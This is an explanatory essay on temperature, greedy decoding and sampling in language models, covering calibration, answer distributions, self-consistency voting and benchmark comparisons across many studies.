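# Does deterministic decoding remove a language model's uncertainty or only hide it?

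## What does setting the temperature to zero change?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A decoder, which is ordinary software around the network, picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. Most decoders pick partly at random, so a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer on every run.

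*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, recommends deterministic runs for regression testing, where a programmer needs to know what caused a change in behaviour, and for replaying a system's steps after a failure. Some users also expect a low temperature to prevent hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one user calls a temperature fixed at 1 "useless if you want only deterministic answers and no-hallucination". Greedy decoding can make an answer repeatable, but a repeatable answer can still be false.

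### From scores to a printed token

For each token *i* in its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, the network first computes a raw score *z*ᵢ, which engineers call a logit. A score may be negative, and the scores need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, with the temperature *T* as a divisor:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

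The exponential makes every term positive, and the denominator makes the terms sum to 1. At *T* = 1 the division does nothing.

Suppose a question has a one-token answer, and the probabilities at *T* = 1 come to 45% for answer A, 30% for B and 25% for C, with nothing left over for any other token. Scores of 2.00, 1.59 and 1.41 would give those shares (to within rounding). So would 102.00, 101.59 and 101.41, since a constant added to every score cancels out of the fraction. Only the gaps between scores matter, and a lower temperature widens them:

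$$\frac{p_T(A)}{p_T(B)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{z_A - z_B}{T}\right)$$

At *T* = 1, A is 1.5 times as likely as B. Changing the temperature raises this ratio to the power 1/*T*, so it is 2.25 at *T* = 0.5, about 7.6 at *T* = 0.2, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ at *T* = 0.01. B keeps some probability at every temperature above zero, but that probability becomes negligible well before the temperature reaches zero.

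| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy of the printed answer (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 39% | 32% | 29% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 25% | 18% | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.53 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Entropy, in the last column, measures how evenly probability divides among the options:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability. For three options, it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), when each has a probability of one third. The example's entropy of 1.07 nats is close to that maximum, although A has a clear lead.

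The softmax formula cannot produce the bottom row of the table, because a temperature of zero would require dividing by zero. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, software usually treats zero as a special case and switches to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This matches the limit of the formula as *T* approaches 0, except when two tokens tie exactly for the highest probability. The limit would then split the probability evenly between them, but greedy decoding picks the same one every time, typically the one with the lower number in the vocabulary list, so the choice is as consistent as if that token had a probability of 1.

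Although the last column falls from 1.07 to 0, the network's weights and scores are the same in every row. B still has its 30% at *T* = 1, but the decoder doesn't use that number at temperature zero.

*T* = 1 has a special claim to be the setting that gives the model's real distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that training fits the unscaled probabilities to the text in the corpus, and that sampling from them unaltered is the only decoding rule that reproduces the fitted distribution exactly. One could object that *T* = 1 is just another setting. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) comes close to this view when it remarks that choosing a temperature in effect means using a different language model. That is right as a description of the system's output, since a model with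 a greedy decoder produces text with no randomness, but greedy decoding is something a user does to the fitted distribution after training.

Output can be repeatable without setting the temperature to zero. A sampling decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, one for each option, and draws a pseudo-random number to choose among them. A deterministic algorithm produces that number, so fixing the algorithm's starting value, the seed, also fixes the draw. If the draw is 0.60, it falls in B's piece, and the system will print B on every run with that seed at *T* = 1, even though A is still more probable. This repetition doesn't mean the model has become sure of B. Greedy decoding has the advantage of repeating the most probable option, but the fact that an answer repeats is no more informative under greedy decoding than under sampling with a fixed seed.

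Deployed services also repeat their outputs less reliably at temperature zero than the theory predicts. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how small numerical differences on shared hardware can tip a near-tie between tokens, even under greedy decoding. Some models no longer let users set the temperature. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set it to 1 by default in their programming interfaces, and that several frontier models now reject any other sampling values. A user in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message stating that a model does not support a temperature of 0.2, only 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

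### Counting answers instead of strings

Real answers mostly run to more than one token, and then the same answer can take many forms. Asked for the capital of France, a model may produce "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Each is a separate string with its own probability, and none of those probabilities says how strongly the model leans towards Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, handle this with a function that maps every output to the answer it expresses. The probability of an answer *a* is then the sum over all the strings *s* that map to it:

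$$P(a) = \sum_{s\,:\,s \text{ expresses } a} p(s)$$

These sums, taken at *T* = 1, form the answer distribution. The modal answer is the one with the largest sum. The distribution's spread is how much it is divided among different answers, and entropy is one way to measure this spread.

Comparing individual strings without summing the probabilities of equivalent ones can mislead. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observed that different wordings of one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability. A correct answer with several common wordings can therefore rank below a wrong answer with only one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes a remedy, which is to choose the most likely group of equivalent strings rather than the most likely string. The problem does not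 arise with A, B and C because each answer is one token, so greedy decoding prints the modal answer, A. For longer answers, greedy decoding may not print the modal answer.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly for open-ended text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token continuations. Nakkiran and colleagues instead estimate the sum by sampling many outputs at *T* = 1, using a strong second language model to reduce each one to a short canonical answer, and counting the answers. The estimate depends on the number of samples and on which answers the second model treats as the same.

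### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty

Someone who calls a model's output uncertain may mean that it is chosen at random, so another run may produce a different output. In the example, this uncertainty is 1.07 nats at *T* = 1. Setting the temperature to zero makes decoding greedy, which reduces this uncertainty to zero by construction.

"Uncertainty" can also mean the spread of the answer distribution, which here is the 45/30/25 split. This spread exists before the decoder acts, and its entropy is 1.07 nats in every row of the table.

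Uncertainty can also mean the chance that the printed answer is false. This is usually what a reader cares about, and neither the scores nor the temperature settles it, because it depends on the world. Calibration, an agreement between stated probability and observed frequency, would connect it to the spread. Nakkiran and colleagues take the modal answer's share as the model's confidence and call a model calibrated if, among the questions where that share is 70%, the modal answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. If the model in the example were calibrated, then across many questions where the modal answer's share is 45%, that answer would be wrong 55% of the time, even though greedy decoding would print it on every run.

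Calibration also shows why the sharpened percentages in the table don't measure confidence. At *T* = 0.2, the share of A is 84%, but A is right exactly as often as before, so treating 84% as its chance of being correct would overstate its reliability by 39 percentage points. Temperature can still change how often a system errs, because it changes how often the system prints B and C.

How closely real models meet the definition has to be measured, and there is a reason in principle for caution. Aboulalaâ stresses that training pushes a model towards calibration on the event "this token comes next", which is different from the event "this assertion is true". A false sentence that people often write is a likely continuation. Nakkiran and colleagues consider next-token calibration meaningful for true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole response. The two positions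 are compatible, because predicting the text is nearly the same as predicting the truth when the text after a question is usually its correct answer, but not when the corpus repeats a mistake.

### Division without doubt

A model can spread its probability over several answers because it is unsure which is right or because several are right. Suppose it splits its probability 45/30/25 over three one-token answers to each of two questions. The first question asks for the atomic number of some element. At most one of the three answers can be right, so sampling could produce at least two different wrong answers. The second asks for a prime number below 6, and the three answers are 2, 3 and 5, all of which are right. The entropy is 1.07 nats in both cases, but greedy decoding discards uncertainty about the right answer in the first and harmless variety in the second.

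Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, raise this difficulty for decoding methods that use only the shape of the distribution. When two answers both have high probability, one cannot tell from the probabilities whether both are acceptable or the model is uncertain which is correct. Grouping strings by meaning solves part of the problem. In Herbold and Lemmerich's example, it merges "Edinburgh" with "Edinborough", so that a difference in spelling no longer looks like doubt about the capital of Scotland. It does not merge the three primes, because they differ in meaning. Herbold and Lemmerich say that an analyst has to state the respect in which outputs count as the same, and they allow correctness as one such respect. By that standard the primes form a single group and the spread disappears. However, applying it requires already knowing which answers are correct,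 which a user with a real question does not know.

### Removed, or concealed?

The forum user's remark about hallucination is a blunt form of the claim that determinism removes uncertainty. A more careful form is that lower-ranked tokens are disproportionately mistakes, so a decoder that never picks them makes fewer mistakes. Troshin and colleagues give an example from a school arithmetic problem about the cost of sports gear. At one point, the model (an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1) has to write the price of a pair of cleats. The most probable token, 20, leads to the correct total of 115, while a less probable token, 30, leads to 105. They looked at such number positions in 100 solutions and found that sampling there tended to produce wrong totals, especially where entropy was high. But greedy decoding had got all 100 solutions right, so sampling could only match it or do worse. The study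 shows that a random draw can make a correct solution wrong, but not how often one would correct a wrong solution.

Joshi and colleagues take the opposing view that a language model represents a distribution over outputs, not a function with one value per prompt, so reducing it to one canonical output hides the properties that an evaluator most needs to see. They grant that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits, but they would not make it the default aim. In their abstract, they describe determinism as both "killing" the ability to model uncertainty and "hiding" it. Only "hiding" is accurate, because greedy decoding leaves the model's *T* = 1 distribution unchanged.

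The claims that deterministic decoding removes uncertainty and that it only hides it conflict less than they seem to. Setting the temperature to zero clearly removes the random choice among answers. Whether it also removes false answers is disputed, and depends on how often the most likely answer, A, is right when B and C are wrong. The claim that it hides uncertainty matters only if the spread of probabilities is informative. If answers are wrong more often when the probabilities are split 45/30/25 than when they are split 95/3/2, a decoder that prints A in both cases omits information the reader could have used. If the split mostly reflects differences in wording, or several good answers, very little is lost.

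## What is gained by always printing the top answer?

On questions with a single right answer, always printing the top answer is usually more accurate than sampling, and a short calculation gives the size of the gain.

### One random draw against the favourite

Suppose the model in the 45/30/25 example is calibrated for all three answers, so that across many questions with this split A is right 45% of the time, B 30% and C 25%. (Nakkiran and colleagues' definition of calibration covers only the modal answer, but this calculation needs it for B and C too.) Greedy decoding prints A every time, so its chance of being right is the largest share:

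$$p_{\max} = 0.45$$

A sampling decoder at *T* = 1 prints each answer *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and that answer is then right with probability *p*(*a*). The draw is independent of the truth, so the two probabilities multiply:

$$\sum_a p(a)^2 = 0.45^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.355$$

Greedy decoding is therefore right 45% of the time, and a single random draw is right 35.5% of the time. When the draw picks an answer other than A, the chance of being right falls from 45% to about 28%. By the same calculation, lowering the temperature raises the accuracy of a random draw to 37.7% at *T* = 0.5 and 42.4% at *T* = 0.2.

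A calibrated model never does worse with greedy decoding, whatever the split, because no share is larger than *p*max:

$$\sum_a p(a)^2 \le p_{\max}\sum_a p(a) = p_{\max}$$

Sampling and always printing the top answer are right equally often when one answer has all the probability, or when several answers share it evenly. No other random rule can beat always printing the top answer either, because a mixture of answers is right at a weighted average of their individual rates, and an average can't exceed the largest of them.

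Deterministic decoding removes the errors that the random draw adds. In the example, it cuts the error rate from 64.5% to 55%, so the printed answer is still wrong more often than right.

All of this assumes that answers are scored as either right or wrong. Aboulalaâ notes that the most probable output is the best choice under this scoring rule, but objects to using the rule for whole texts because it gives no credit for coming close. The objection is weaker for a date or a multiple-choice letter, where a close answer usually gets no credit anyway.

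### Without calibration

Suppose a model gives answer A to a factual question a probability of 45% and answer B 30%. Greedy decoding prints A on every run, so it is always right if A is true and always wrong if B is true. Sampling is right on 45% of runs if A is true and on 30% if B is true. On a group of questions where the model favours the same misconception, greedy decoding would give no right answers and sampling would give some.

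Whether greedy decoding gives more correct answers than sampling depends on how often A is right among questions with this split. Call that rate *r*, and suppose B is right whenever A is wrong, which is the least favourable case for greedy decoding. Sampling is then right at the rate 0.45*r* + 0.30(1 − *r*), which equals *r* when *r* is about 35%. Greedy decoding therefore does better if the model's 45% confidence in A is well calibrated, and it still matches sampling if that confidence is almost 10 percentage points too high.

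### A theorem about greedy decoding

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, turn this reasoning into a theorem that allows for calibration errors. They argue that greedy decoding suits questions about images because the answers are mostly short and a wrong one usually reflects missing or ambiguous evidence.

Let *r*(*a*) be the chance that answer *a* is right, as opposed to *p*(*a*), the share the model gives it. One calibration error, *E*top, is the average gap between the two for the favourite answer. Another, *E*draw, is the average gap for answers drawn by the sampler. Greedy decoding is at least as accurate as that sampler if

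$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{\max} - p(a)\,] \;\ge\; E_{\text{top}} + E_{\text{draw}}$$

where the average on the left runs over questions and over the sampler's draws. The proof bounds each method separately. Greedy decoding is right at least as often as its average confidence minus *E*top. Sampling is right at most as often as the average share of the drawn answers plus *E*draw. If the lower bound for greedy decoding is at least as high as the upper bound for sampling, greedy decoding can't lose.

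In the running example, the left side is 0.45 − 0.355 = 0.095. A perfectly calibrated model has zero on the right, so the condition holds. Now suppose the three answers are in fact right 38%, 35% and 27% of the time. The two errors come to 0.07 and 0.05, which together exceed 0.095, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Yet greedy decoding would still score 38% against 34% for sampling. Chen and colleagues are clear that their conditions are sufficient only, and that a failed condition is a reason to compare decoders by experiment. (They also prove a second condition, based on squared errors, which can hold when the lower-ranked answers are badly calibrated.)

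They propose checking the condition in advance on a small labelled set. Using 200 questions about charts, they subtracted the right side from the left for "top-*k*" sampling, which draws only from the *k* most probable options. The result was positive for *k* from 2 to 5, with a maximum of 0.275. That is too large for top-*k* sampling, because a draw that returns the favourite adds nothing to the left side, so the left side can't exceed *p*max(1 − *p*max), which is at most 0.25. They probably compared the favourite with the answer at rank *k*, which would fit their description of the calibration errors as "rank-conditioned". This is a reasonable check that the favourite beats the runners-up on average, but the accuracy scores are better evidence because the check could miss a set of divided questions on which a runner-up is right more often.

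### Charts, images and one exception

The clearest scores come from ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. Qwen2.5-VL 3B, an open model that reads images and text, answered 83.12% of the benchmark's 1,920 questions correctly with greedy decoding. With plain sampling at *T* = 1, it averaged 76.14% over four random seeds, and at *T* = 2 its accuracy fell to 48.33%. Plain sampling at *T* = 1 is a weak baseline, which explains part of the seven-point gap. The best sampler Chen and colleagues tried, which used *T* = 0.7 and discarded the least probable tokens, reached 81.13%.

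They also checked how often the model's first, second and later choices on ChartQA were right. After they rescaled the top five candidates' shares to sum to 1, the first had an average share of 87.6% and was right 86.2% of the time. The second had 7.8% and was right 7.4% of the time, and the shares of the third, fourth and fifth also matched their accuracy. These results are close to the calibration that the sum-of-squares calculation assumes, at least on average. The first candidate's accuracy here was slightly higher than the 83.12% for greedy decoding in the main results.

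The random draws also produced some bizarre mistakes. Among 177 cases where greedy decoding was right and top-*k* sampling was wrong, one sampled answer was 26000 where the chart showed 2.6, and others were "Yes" in response to a question about a number. Only 2.5% of the wrong answers were close in meaning to the correct one. But like Troshin and colleagues' arithmetic solutions, these cases can't show how often a random draw would correct a greedy mistake, because greedy decoding was right in all of them.

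Chen and colleagues compared the decoders in 27 settings, covering three models, three benchmarks and three temperatures. Sampling beat greedy decoding in only one. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 34.78% with greedy decoding and 35.67% with top-*p* sampling at *T* = 1, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the total probability. This exception is consistent with the theory, because LLaVA's top answers were noticeably less well calibrated than those of the Qwen models on ChartQA. But the evidence is weak, because the margin of 0.89 points is about the size of the variation between random seeds, and plain sampling at the same temperature scored only 32.89%, below greedy decoding.

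In a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greedy decoding helped most in choosing the final answer. Chen and colleagues sampled Qwen3-VL-Thinking 4B's reasoning as usual and then chose only the final answer greedily. This improved accuracy in 17 of 18 combinations of sampler and benchmark, by up to 2.9 points. Making the reasoning greedy as well did not reliably improve accuracy further. On MMMU, fully greedy decoding scored 54.11%, slightly below every version with sampled reasoning and a greedy answer.

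### Where sampling wins

Greedy decoding has a similar advantage in text-only models, with more exceptions. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 sampled runs at *T* = 1 for seven models. The scores below cover three of those models, with greedy decoding first and the sampling average second.

| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
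| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| MixEval (short factual answers) | 89.2 / 88.8 | 74.6 / 72.5 | 76.2 / 76.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
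| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |

The largest gains are in programming, where one bad token can break a whole program. If each token had a 1% chance of being a harmful error, only 37% of hundred-token programs would be free of such errors. Greedy decoding avoids them if the most probable tokens form a working program.

Sampling did better on AlpacaEval 2 for six of the seven models, although the difference was clearly within noise for Qwen2-7B. In this benchmark, another language model judges responses to open-ended requests, many of which have several good answers. The sum-of-squares argument doesn't apply to such requests, because there is no single right answer for the favourite to match. Song and colleagues also suggest that the requests are simpler than those in Arena-Hard, half of them being requests for information. On the creative tasks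 in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, Llama-3-8B scored almost the same either way (42.2 greedy, 42.4 sampled), but Qwen2-7B dropped from 39.6 to 31.4 when it sampled.

Llama-3-8B is a harder case because it also did better with sampling on MMLU-Redux, where each question has one correct option. Song and colleagues don't explain why. The Qwen2-7B result on the same benchmark is also doubtful. They give its greedy score as 64.4 in one table and 61.0 in another, so greedy decoding beats the sampling score of 61.7 in the first table but not in the second.

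A model can print the right answer even when its distribution is far from settled on it, as one GSM8K question shows. Manny has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class he attends. The task is to find how many classes he can miss. The answer is four, because attending six costs exactly $10 each. Qwen2-7B answered 4 with greedy decoding but was wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Its greedy solution calculated that each class costs $6, then subtracted that 6 from the ten classes, confusing dollars with classes. The result is correct by luck, and greedy decoding would repeat it on every run.

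Sampling can also help when a system draws many answers and then chooses among them. Llama-3-8B solved 67.6% of GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, but for 98.3% of them at least one of 128 samples was correct. Reaching 98.3% would require knowing the answers in advance. When Song and colleagues chose among samples using reward models, which score responses for quality, accuracy was about 84% to 86%. Majority voting is another way to choose. So the argument for greedy decoding over a single random sample doesn't extend to methods that use the whole set.

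### Newer models

For several frontier models of 2026, choosing between greedy decoding and sampling at *T* = 1 makes little difference to accuracy. In *Sophon* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 1 to 5 points higher at *T* = 1 than at zero, while the older GPT-4o scored about 11 points lower. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D objects, the output quality of Gemini 3 Flash and Pro was indistinguishable across temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.

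*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison. It tested four recent open models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August. A complete answer had to give both versions. Changing only the temperature, from 1 to 0, changed the rate of complete answers by less than half a percentage point for every model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The rate of outright failures also changed little. GPT-OSS-120B gave a wrong answer, or none of the documented ones, to 24.4% of questions at *T* = 1 and 23.0% at *T* = 0. In this test, a low temperature neither caused most of the errors nor eliminated them, contrary to the forum user's hope of "no-hallucination".

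Greedy decoding still has a large advantage in some exacting tasks. In a test where models convert tree-shaped expressions into text and back, *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) reports that Phi-4's accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 13.9% at temperature 1. Accuracy fell most on expressions with five levels of nesting and stayed between 53% and 63% on those with two.

Reasoning models, however, can score worse with greedy decoding than with sampling. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found that greedy scores for Qwen2.5-Math stayed within 1.7 points of its sampled scores on average, but that DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored 12 to 18 points lower with greedy decoding than at *T* = 0.6 because it fell into endless repetition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found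 that, at low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model looped in 76% of its responses to competition mathematics problems and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%.

Pipis and colleagues explain one cause of loops with a simple case. Suppose that, at some step in a proof, 70% of the training texts make progress and 30% restate a known fact. If the model can't tell which of five possible moves makes progress, its best fit to the texts gives each of them 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable choice. Greedy decoding then chooses it every time the situation recurs, while sampling tries one of the other moves 70% of the time. The most probable choice leads nowhere even though the probabilities are as good as this model can make them, because the advantage of the top answer applies to whole answers and not to each step towards one. Pipis and colleagues regard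 a higher temperature as a stopgap, since it breaks the loops but the model still can't tell which move is right.

Loops also complicate the advice for answering questions from documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, though the typical difference between the best and worst temperatures was only about 2 points for the shortest documents. With long documents, endless generation was up to 48 times as common at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

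Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, also tested fabrication by asking about people and things that appear nowhere in the documents. A higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of combinations, and Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. But this compares temperature zero with the best of three higher temperatures. If temperature had no effect, zero would have the lowest rate about a quarter of the time. It had the lowest rate in 47% of combinations, so the result, if anything, mildly favours temperature zero.

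### Accuracy on average, doubt on each question

Accuracy scores don't show where the gain from greedy decoding comes from. For a calibrated model, the gain is *p*max minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer, 4.6 points for a 95/3/2 split and 9.5 points for a 45/30/25 split. All of the improvement therefore comes from questions on which the model spreads its probability over more than one answer. In this comparison, the top answer is wrong 55% of the time in the split with the larger gain and 5% of the time in the other.

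A benchmark score combines these cases. Qwen2.5-VL's 83.12% on ChartQA means about 1,596 right answers and 324 wrong ones. The score is a good reason to prefer the top answer to a random draw, but someone reading one answer about one chart can't learn from it how much probability the model gave that answer.

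## Is the deterministic answer the one the model favours most?

The argument for always printing the top answer depends on greedy decoding printing that answer. It does so for one-token answers such as A, but with longer answers it may print a different one, because it picks one token at a time without comparing whole answers.

### How greedy decoding can miss the favourite

Suppose a model responds to a problem with two tokens. The first sets the method (a, b or c), and the second gives the answer (X, Y or Z). Each row of the table shows a first token, its probability, and the probabilities of the answers that can follow it.

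| First token | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a (0.40) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b (0.35) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| c (0.25) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of the answer distribution | 23.5% | 17% | 59.5% |

Greedy decoding takes a, because 0.40 is the largest probability at the first step, and then X, because 0.5 is the largest after a. It prints X on every run. But the modal answer is Z, which the model can reach by all three routes:

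$$P(Z) = 0.40 \times 0.2 + 0.35 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.595$$

The same sum for X is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.235, so Z is about two and a half times as probable as X, the answer that greedy decoding prints.

Greedy decoding also misses the most probable text. It picks a over b because a is slightly more probable, 0.40 against 0.35, and it can't go back. But the most likely next token has a probability of only 0.5 after a, compared with 0.9 after b. The text "a X" therefore has a probability of 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, while "b Z" has 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315. Aboulalaâ gives the general rule that taking the maximum at each step does not maximise the product of the steps.

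A decoder that found the most probable text would print Z in this example, but only because of the particular probabilities chosen. Suppose that after a the model gave X a probability of 0.9 and Z 0.1. Then "a X" would be the most probable text, at 0.36, and greedy decoding would find it. Z would still be the most probable answer, with 55.5% against 39.5% for X, because its probability is the sum of three texts, each below 0.36. Holtzman and colleagues observed the same kind of competition between "computer" and "PC", but between different wordings rather than different lines of reasoning.

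Lowering the temperature can even change which answer leads. For one-token answers it never does, but in the X, Y, Z example the sharpening applies at each token separately:

| Temperature | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23.5% | 17% | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 12% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 4% | 38% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who sampled at *T* = 0.2 and saw mostly X would get the wrong idea of the model's distribution at *T* = 1.

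As shown earlier, greedy decoding never does worse than a random draw from a calibrated model when it returns the top answer. In this example it returns X, which isn't the top answer, and it does worse. If X, Y and Z are right as often as their shares imply, greedy decoding is right 23.5% of the time, compared with 43.8% for a single draw at *T* = 1. Still, greedy decoding beat the average sampled run on most of the benchmarks that Song and colleagues tried, so questions like this one are probably a minority.

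### Taking a vote

One could try to get closer to the modal answer with beam search, which looks for more probable text by keeping several partial texts at each step instead of one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tried this on UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy fell from 23.6% with one beam (greedy decoding) to 19.3% with five and 16.1% with ten. On simpler arithmetic, accuracy with the same numbers of beams was 10.7%, 12.0% and 11.3%. UL2 was poor at both tasks, so these results are weak evidence about better models, but they don't suggest that more probable texts have better answers.

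Wang and colleagues proposed a different method, self-consistency. They used chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. Then they sampled up to 40 solutions to each problem and returned the most common final answer. Two samples with the same final answer both count as votes for it, even if their reasoning differs completely. In the example, "a Z", "b Z" and "c Z" would all be votes for Z.

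With enough samples, the vote returns the modal answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound on how many are enough. If there are *n* possible answers and the modal answer leads the runner-up by a margin γ, a vote of *K* samples returns the modal answer with probability at least

$$1 - (n-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

Z leads X by 0.36, so the bound guarantees at least an 85% chance that Z wins a vote of 40 samples, though the actual chance is above 99%. For the 45/30/25 split, the lead is only 0.15, and guaranteeing 95% takes 328 samples. Wang and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, so their vote estimates the favourite of a somewhat sharpened distribution, which may not be the favourite at *T* = 1.

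The gains over greedy decoding were large. The table shows the percentage of questions that two of the models answered correctly, first with greedy decoding and then with the vote of 40 samples. The GPT-3 version is code-davinci-002.

| Benchmark | PaLM-540B | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5 / 74.4 | 60.1 / 78.0 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 35.8 / 48.3 | 39.8 / 52.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions needing several facts) | 75.3 / 81.6 | 73.4 / 79.8 |
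| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2 / 88.7 | 83.6 / 87.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 79.0 / 80.7 | 79.0 / 81.5 |

These scores also set a minimum for how often the two methods disagree. If the vote's accuracy on GSM8K is 17.9 percentage points higher, it must differ from the greedy answer on at least 17.9% of the questions. The real rate is probably higher, because the score doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another, or when a correction on one question cancels a new mistake on another. For PaLM on CommonsenseQA, the minimum is only 1.7%.

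In one GSM8K problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both distances and got the correct answer, 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct solutions tend to agree on the answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect solutions tend to give different answers.

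Giving more probable texts extra weight in the vote usually doesn't improve accuracy and can lower it. When Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's GSM8K solutions by its total probability, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 59.9%, only a little above greedy decoding. Probable texts already appear more often among the samples, so this weighting counts their probability twice. It also favours short solutions. Adjusting the weights for length raised accuracy to 74.1%, about the same as a plain vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight newer models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat the plain vote.

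### Reasoning models

Voting adds much less to the scores of recent models on the same kind of problem. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 98% with one sample, 99.2% when a second model picked the most consistent answer from three samples, and 99.6% when it picked from fifteen. Loo considers this gain too small to justify using about fifteen times the tokens. The error rate still fell from 2% to 0.4%, which removes four-fifths of the mistakes, though that is only a handful of problems on so easy a test. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. That is one more correct answer in 250 questions.

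Althoubi separates the effect of reasoning from the effects of a model's size and training by including two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning while using the same weights. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one added 1.1 points for the reasoning models, counting the Qwen models in reasoning mode, and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time with one sample, so they had less to gain. The vote removed a quarter of the single-sample errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, where the models made more errors, it removed 16% of them for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. Voting therefore still helps reasoning models, even where the gain in points is small.

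Neither study reports a greedy baseline. Loo's baseline was a single sampled chain and Althoubi's was one sample at *T* = 0.6, so both studies measure how much a vote improves on a typical sample, not how often greedy decoding misses the modal answer. Greedy decoding must miss it fairly often for some reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill did much worse with greedy decoding because it fell into endless repetition before giving an answer.

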